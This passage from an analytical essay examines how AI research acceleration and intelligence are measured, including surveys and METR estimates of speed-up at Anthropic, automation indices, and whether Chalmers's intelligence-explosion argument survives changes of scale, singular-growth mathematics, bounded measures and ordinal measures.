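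To estimate the effect on research as a whole, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, also stresses that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

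Sometimes the unaided time is largely hypothetical. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Dividing four years by the time Claude took would give an enormous speed-up, but Anthropic gives the project as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude.

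### A sustained doubling of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, the company must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from computing power or other inputs. In November 2026, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

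METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

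Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

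Part of the evidence is a roughly doubled rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a different quantity from a research speed-up of 2. The doubled rate compares two periods in which models improved over different stretches of the capability scale, so it is reliable only to the extent that the index is an interval scale. A speed-up doesn't depend on that assumption, because it compares how long the same stretch takes with and without AI.

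A speed-up measured against the old rate of progress can also differ in size from one measured against the rate people would now reach without AI. Suppose research now moves at twice the old rate. If good ideas have become harder to find, so that people working alone would progress at only 80% of the old rate, AI has sped up research by a factor of 2.5. If instead a larger supply of chips would have raised the unaided rate to 1.25 times the old one, the factor is only 1.6. Anthropic's condition about the cause is meant to exclude acceleration from chips, but applying it means estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, which can't be measured by timing actual research.

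### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of how much of the company's research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes this measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

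Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and concluded that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

The six levels are ordinal, so AL4 is not twice AL2. The share of work at a level has a true zero, but it cannot exceed 100%, so once Claude leads all the work, a much better successor would get the same score. The share rose at least 26-fold in six months and can rise less than fourfold more.

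The share of research work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster research becomes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Raising the share done instantly from 90% to 99% would raise the limit from 10 times to 100 times. An AI system could also lead all the research but take as long as people do. Anthropic's index and METR's estimate can therefore rise at very different rates without either being wrong.

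In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that automation may change the tasks involved, for instance by shifting human researchers towards checking whether AI systems designed and ran experiments correctly. The 1% in February and the 26% in August may therefore be shares of different work. They propose 14 metrics, including headcount, how researchers spend their time, and the share of the research budget spent on computing power. They conclude that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together.

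Of the 14, a randomised trial that compares people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same tasks comes closest to measuring a speed-up. It would let researchers observe the unaided time instead of guessing it. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled participants. Chan and colleagues also note that the gap between teams depends on how expert the people are, and that well-defined tasks favour AI working alone while ambiguous ones favour collaboration. They caution that benchmark scores may show that full automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

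### Intelligence defined as design ability

Thorstad accused Chalmers of equivocating between intelligence and the capacity to design. Defining a system's intelligence as its contribution to AI research removes the ambiguity by making the two the same. But it also makes half of the proportionality thesis true by definition, since a system that is 10% more intelligent must then be 10% better at AI research. No example, including Turing and the computer, can then be evidence for or against that half.

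The definition leaves open how much better the next system is. In the earlier example, an AI system with a speed-up of 1.5 helps a team build one with a speed-up of 2. Strict tracking requires this successor to help build one with a speed-up of 2.67, but the definition doesn't imply that it will. The resulting system might have a speed-up of only 2.2, because the easy improvements are gone or because experiments take as long as ever. Critics can therefore accept the definition and still expect diminishing returns.

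A defender can reasonably reply that a definition is legitimate if the rest of the claim can be tested. If a scale only has to rank systems in the right order, examiners can rescore every successor at 10% above its creator. They cannot do this once everyone has agreed to score systems by speed-up, because they can measure whether research that took 12 months now takes 6.

The existing measurements don't yet provide such a test. Checking whether the improvement factor falls would require a separate speed-up for each of at least three generations. METR's estimate is a single figure, and its interval of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show a change between generations. Anthropic's programming task compares successive models, but the company's staff built all of them with help from earlier models. The differences between Claude models therefore don't show what each model could have designed by itself,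 which is what Chalmers's premise is about.

Defining intelligence this way also narrows the conclusion. A hundredfold speed-up might come from a vast number of ordinary researchers, or from a system that is brilliant at training models and poor at everything else. Chalmers's definition of AI++ requires more than either, so the argument still depends on his second premise, that the capacities people care about rise along with G. Research speed gives some reason to expect this, since faster research should sooner produce any ability that AI research can produce, but it gives no reason to think that AI research can produce all the capacities people care about.

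## What the scales share, where they differ, and which claims hold on all of them

A 10% rise in research speed has a definite meaning, but it describes research rather than the system's intelligence. Every scale with a real zero has a similar weakness. The scales closer to general ability have no real zero, so a percentage rise on them has no definite meaning.

| Scale | What it counts | Real zero | Permitted rescaling | What "10% more" means | What happens at the top |
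|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | Rank among people of the same age | No | Any that keeps the order | Nothing | No finite score for a system that outranks everyone |
| Elo rating | Logarithm of the odds of winning | No | Multiply, add a constant | Nothing | Stops at perfect play in games that have it |
| Strength in a game | Odds of winning | Yes | Multiply; raise to a power if the rules of a contest change | 10% better odds in one contest | Infinite for a player who never loses |
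| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Results on many benchmarks | No | Multiply, add a constant, if the formula is right | Nothing | Needs ever-harder benchmarks |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations | Yes | Multiply | 10% more operations | Limits on chips, money and energy |
| Logarithm of compute | Tenfold increases in operations | No | Multiply, add a constant | Nothing | The same limits |
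| Effective compute | Operations times efficiency | Yes | Multiply, if efficiency gains are the same at every size | 10% more operations with the reference algorithm | The same limits, and a limit on efficiency |
| 50% time horizon | Human working time | Yes | Multiply; powers fit the results equally well | Tasks 10% longer at the same success rate | Infinite, possibly near human level |
| Research speed-up | Time without AI divided by time with AI | Yes, but a useless system scores 1 | None | Research 10% faster | Infinite if people could never get the result |

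Converting operations, working hours or months of research into an amount of intelligence requires a further assumption that none of the measurements provides. The last column also shows a difficulty for Chalmers's argument, whose conclusion is about systems far above human level. At that level, most of these scales end, need new tests or become infinite.

### The case against any capability scale

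In *General capability*, an essay from August 2026, Gregory Lewis argues that nobody has a good vertical axis for a graph of AI capability. A useful measurement depends on how the score relates to the trait being tested, and how that trait relates to what people care about. Order is preserved even when both relationships are loose, so someone who scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. The sizes of differences are preserved only if both relationships are almost exact, as they are for sprinting, where a person who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Running speed also helps a footballer, but running twice as fast doesn't make anyone twice as good at football.

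Lewis applies this to the two best-known graphs of AI progress. The ECI rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards. He considers them essentially the same graph with a transformed axis. On METR's tasks, each further 6% of the total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. His explanation is that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in task length.

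He also points out that if hours are the right unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of time to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

Both graphs show progress speeding up in 2024, but Lewis suspects that they share a distortion, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. Developers released the first reasoning models around the time researchers released many new tests of reasoning, and the newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar join between very short tasks and longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the index may have measured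 the models correctly even as the benchmarks became sharper.

One reader replied that the worry should be tested, and proposed recalculating the ECI with different formulas, or with only benchmarks older than the model in question. Lewis expected the acceleration to remain in both cases, though slightly weaker in the second. He still would not count such a result as proof, because every version would assume that all benchmarks share one curve relating score to capability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a related post, similarly criticizes people who plot benchmark scores over time and look for speed-ups and inflection points. A reader there recommended tests that work more like an IQ test than a school exam and predict results better. Better prediction would strengthen the first link, but would not show that equal steps in the score are equal gains.

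The history of temperature is the best reason to hope for a proper scale of intelligence. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so early thermometers gave slightly different readings, and physicists reached a proper scale by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis allows that the study of AI could go the same way. But measures of AI can differ much more than those readings did, since one measure can be the exponential of another, and AI researchers have few fixed points like freezing and boiling to check their scales against.

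### Which claims survive a change of scale

Rescaling changes the numbers assigned to machines, but not which machine is better, which one designed which, or when each appeared. Claims that use only these facts therefore hold on every scale. In the table, Z is a particular system, specified by what it can do.

| Claim | After any rescaling that keeps the order | After a change of unit and zero | After a change of unit only |
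|---|---|---|---|
| One system is more intelligent than another | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No system in the line surpasses Z | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The line passes Z within 12 generations | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The line passes Z within five years | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One gain is twice as large as another | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Progress has sped up | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
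| Each system is 10% better than its creator | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| Intelligence grows by a fixed percentage each year | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| Each percentage gain is smaller than the last | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

The ceiling in the second row has to be a particular system, because rescaling can remove a ceiling that is only a number, such as the earlier 121.4.

Release dates are the same on any scale, but they show less about the speed of progress than they seem to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, and GPT-5 came out 14 months after that. The ECI gain was much larger in the second interval, but that means faster progress only if equal steps on the index are equal gains in intelligence.

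Sceptics have argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that the shape of growth depends on the scale. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, including that growth may look exponential on one measure of intelligence and linear on its logarithm, which makes the prediction of ever-faster growth unclear. The replies that Everitt and colleagues spell out mostly concern his other objections. For example, Walsh remarks that a dog would never play decent chess however fast it thought, and they reply that machines may also use more powerful mental representations.

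Walsh is right about measurement, but his point weakens another of his objections, that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns. A sceptic who claims diminishing returns has to name and defend a scale, just as a proponent who claims exponential growth does.

Sceptics can restate their case in terms that hold on every scale. They might argue that no system can design anything better than a certain system Z, or that each new generation will take longer to build than the last. They can also argue from the number of chips or researchers needed to reach a particular system, which does not depend on how anyone scores that system. Proponents can make the opposite claims in the same terms, but neither side can infer these claims from the shape of a curve alone.

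### When growth without limit appears on both scales

The claim that growth is singular, meaning that it would pass every finite level before some finite date, is much less sensitive to the choice of scale than other claims about the shape of growth. Ord compared singular growth with growth that is merely faster than exponential.

Let A be a system's score, and suppose that it rises at a rate f(A) that depends only on the score. Each small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to pass every level, starting from A₀, is

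T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If T is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, growth never ends but reaches every level only eventually.

Scale B gives each system the natural logarithm of its score on A. The time between any two systems doesn't depend on the scale, and A passes every finite level exactly when B does. T is therefore the same for A and B, and growth is singular on both or on neither.

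| A after time t | Logarithm of A | Faster than exponential in A | Faster than exponential in the logarithm | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^t | t | No | No | On neither |
| e^(0.05t²) | 0.05t² | Yes | No | On neither |
| e^(e^t) | e^t | Yes | No | On neither |
| 1/(1 − t) | −ln(1 − t) | Yes | Yes | On both, at t = 1 |

The second row shows a score that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Its logarithm grows only as the square of time, so the rising percentages don't mean that a singularity is approaching. In the last row, A has reached 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, while its logarithm has reached only 2.3 and 6.9. Yet both pass every finite level by the same date.

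The result extends beyond logarithms. Ord calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too. Singular growth on one is then singular growth on the other. Elo and strength are similar in a game with no limit on how good play can get. Effective compute and general ability may not be. Ord points out that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Effective compute could then grow without bound while a broader measure of ability did not. A horizon and a success rate are not similar, which is why an infinite horizon may be only a coordinate singularity. A score below a ceiling is also not similar to the same score stretched to infinity, so a rescaling that preserves order does not always preserve singular growth.

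### Generations and the calendar

Chalmers's argument proceeds in generations. Ord shows that when improvement comes in steps like these, growth is singular only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and the score passes every finite level. The first condition does not involve the scale.

Chalmers gives an example that meets both. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this can continue indefinitely. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. This four-year limit comes from the doubling of speed. If each machine gained 10 points instead of 10%, scores would still grow without limit as the four-year mark approached. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, infinitely many generations would still fit into four years, but the scores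 would stay below a finite ceiling.

Chalmers and Ord both doubt that the process could run to infinity. Chalmers expects physical limits, and Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the time per generation arbitrarily close to zero. If every generation takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, so growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time on any scale that gives each system a finite score. Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, one of the few relevant quantities that can be measured without an intelligence scale.

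### What a finite record can show

Whether growth is singular depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Suppose researchers have measured scores from 1 to 1,000 and found that the growth rate is exactly A². Growth is singular if this pattern continues, becomes exponential if the rate rises only in proportion to A beyond 1,000, and stops at 2,000 if the rate falls to zero there. The measurements are consistent with all three outcomes. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth.

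He still treats them as limited evidence, which he assesses using elasticity. This is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when the score rises by 1%. An elasticity above 1 counts somewhat in favour of singular growth, and one below 1 counts against it. But the elasticity of a finite record depends on the scale. If A grows at a rate of A^1.1, the elasticity is always 1.1. On the logarithmic scale, where B = ln A, the same growth has a rate of e^(0.1B) and an elasticity of 0.1 × B, which is only 0.5 when A is about 148 and does not reach 1 until A is about 22,000.

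Researchers who measured the scores from 1 to 22,000 would therefore find evidence for singular growth on one scale and against it on the other, even though growth is singular on both and 63% of the time from A = 1 to the singularity would already have passed. Ord writes that the choice between a measure and its logarithm is not crucial when looking for singular growth. This is true of the condition itself, but the choice does affect what researchers would infer from a finite set of data.

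### A measure with a maximum

Some proposed measures of intelligence have an upper limit. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, averages an agent's expected performance across every possible environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement.

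Given this scale's weights and its way of scoring performance, a percentage gain is meaningful, but only a few such gains may be possible because no score can exceed 1. If humans score 0.5, a line of machines starting at that level can improve by 10% at most seven times. If humans score 0.0001, it can do so at most 96 times. A system 100 times as intelligent as a human is possible only if humans score 0.01 or less. Chalmers's premise that every system in the line can create one better by a fixed ratio is false on this measure if it covers endless generations. His restricted version, which limits the number of generations, could still be true.

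In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether intelligence could explode if it has an upper limit. He uses a chess example in which perfect play has an intelligence of 1. If the best program at time t has intelligence t, its score approaches 1 without any explosion. But on the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1. Hutter thinks this mathematical singularity is probably not a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program that scores 0.001 higher seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

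Hutter suggests that computing speed might still grow dramatically, although a system that makes the same moves faster need not be more intelligent. The consequences of intelligence might also grow, since in a society of agents close to the maximum, a minute advantage might decide who survives or gains power. And if humans score very low on the scale, a rise towards the maximum would look like an explosion to them. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top, but he cannot rule it out.

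The second possibility is a problem for his preference for the original scale. If a lead of 0.001 decides everything near the top and almost nothing near the bottom, equal steps on the scale have very unequal effects. Someone who cares about power would then have some reason to prefer the stretched scale.

### A measure that continues past infinity

Other measures go beyond the ordinary numbers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses ordinals, which extend counting past all the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and larger ordinals.

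The agents on this scale are idealised: they have unlimited time, receive no information from outside and only state truths that they know. Some computer programs are codes for ordinals, and recognising that a complicated program is such a code can take considerable mathematical insight. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a code.

The third premise of Chalmers's argument, that an endless series of significant gains leads to AI++, can fail when intelligence is measured with ordinals. With ordinary numbers, if each machine scores at least one point more than the last, the scores eventually exceed any number, so the series of machines must surpass every other agent. Alexander avoids ordinary numbers because, he argues, this result comes from how they behave and has nothing to do with intelligence. A master agent might spend eternity designing ever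 better machines and deliberately keep each of them below itself. With ordinals, the machines can score 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master scores ω. Chalmers could still exclude this particular case on the grounds that the master lacks the inclination to build a machine that surpasses it.

Alexander also proves that if one agent knows another's code and knows that everything the other knows is true, the first agent ranks higher. The first agent can work out a program that lists all the ordinal codes the second one knows. It also knows that these codes are valid, so it can construct a code for an ordinal above all the ordinals they represent. The second agent's score is at most that ordinal, and the first agent's score must be greater than it.

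Alexander applies this to machine designers. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it builds and would want the machine to believe only true mathematics. If the designer knows that it has succeeded, it ranks above the machine. A series in which each machine designs the next in this way cannot continue forever, because no infinite sequence of ordinals is strictly decreasing. Learning after construction does not avoid the result, since someone could tell the designer everything the machine has observed so far. Alexander allows an exception for two designers who each write half of the code and keep it secret from the other.

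The assumption about truth is the weakest part. Engineers can test a new system and come to trust its mathematics without knowing that all of it is true, and in that case the theorem does not apply. Everitt and colleagues also mention a theory of agents with uncertain mathematical beliefs that avoids some similar obstacles when agents reason about improved versions of themselves. The measure also ignores speed and every skill except one kind of mathematical knowledge, so a machine could be better than its designer at science and programming and still rank lower.

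Alexander's result is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it does show a limit of the claims that still hold after rescaling. Order stays the same when examiners give new numbers to one ability, but it may change when they switch to a different ability.

### Whether intuition can choose the scale

Chalmers restricts his argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. Hutter relies on a similar standard when he distinguishes numerical intelligence, such as an IQ score, from "real" intelligence, meaning what people would intuitively regard as intelligence.

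Lewis observes that people can use intuition to compare some gaps as well as to rank things. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, and similar judgements about animals and people can exclude some scales of intelligence. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a dog 40 and a human 100. The larger gap is between the dog and the human, but on the logarithm of these scores it is between the mouse and the dog. Someone who is sure that the dog is closer to the mouse can reject that logarithm. If the dog scores 20, however, the judgement fits both the scale and its logarithm. Lewis accepts that intuition rules out absurd choices, such as the ECI raised to the power of 250, but he notes in *General capability* that this falls far short of fixing the size of each gap.

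Where intuition does favour one scale over another, it may favour a logarithmic one, the kind on which Chalmers suggested his argument might fail. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 makes the logarithm of the horizon seem more sensible than the horizon itself. Lewis considers the possibility that intuitions about ability are roughly logarithmic, like the eye's response to brightness and the ear's response to sound.

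Intuitions about AI models also depend on things other than ability. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but on Ho and colleagues' scale the second step may be twice as large as the first. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step seem smaller, or that sparse data made their estimates for the older models unreliable. Nobody can tell from intuition alone which explanation is right.

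The most serious problem lies above the human range. Suppose a scale fits every intuition about animals and people, with the most intelligent human at 100. A second scale could agree with it up to 100 and replace each higher score s with 100 + 100 × ln(s/100), which joins smoothly at 100. Every mouse, dog and person has the same score on both scales, so no judgement about those creatures can favour one over the other. The table shows a line of machines that improves by 10% per generation on the first scale.

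| Generation | First scale | Gain in per cent | Second scale | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 109.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 121 | 10 | 119.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 10 | 128.6 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 10 | 338 | 2.9 |

The ratio reading of the proportionality thesis is true of these machines on the first scale but false on the second. Chalmers could say that one scale describes the machines more naturally, but he would be judging systems that nobody has observed.

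### The distance from a mouse to a human

Chalmers defines AI++ as AI whose lead over the most intelligent human is no smaller than that human's lead over a mouse. If "lead" refers to a difference, this definition needs no zero and a change of unit does not affect it, so it is an improvement on "100 times human intelligence".

It still requires comparing a gap below the human level with one above it, and the two scales in the table give different results. With the mouse again at 10, the line reaches AI++ under the difference reading after 7 generations on the first scale and 10 on the second. Under the ratio reading, it takes 25 and 95 generations, respectively.

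People are also in a poor position to judge the upper gap. They can observe both mice and people and see what the mice fail to grasp, but AI++ would be more intelligent than the people judging it. Hutter, who agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis, argues that outside observers would eventually stop recognising further gains, because an advanced society of machines would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Humans who saw only noise could not tell whether the gap between them and the machines was as large as the gap between mice and humans, or twice as large.

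The comparison works better as a statement about abilities. No number of mice could design a bridge, however long they had. Similarly, AI++ would be a system that can do things no number of humans could ever do. This definition needs no scale, but such a system may be impossible, since a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. Adding a deadline solves that problem. AI++ could be a system that achieves in a year certain results that all of humanity could not achieve in a thousand. The results and deadline would be arbitrary, and people would have to estimate what humanity could do in that time, but they would not need to measure the system's intelligence.
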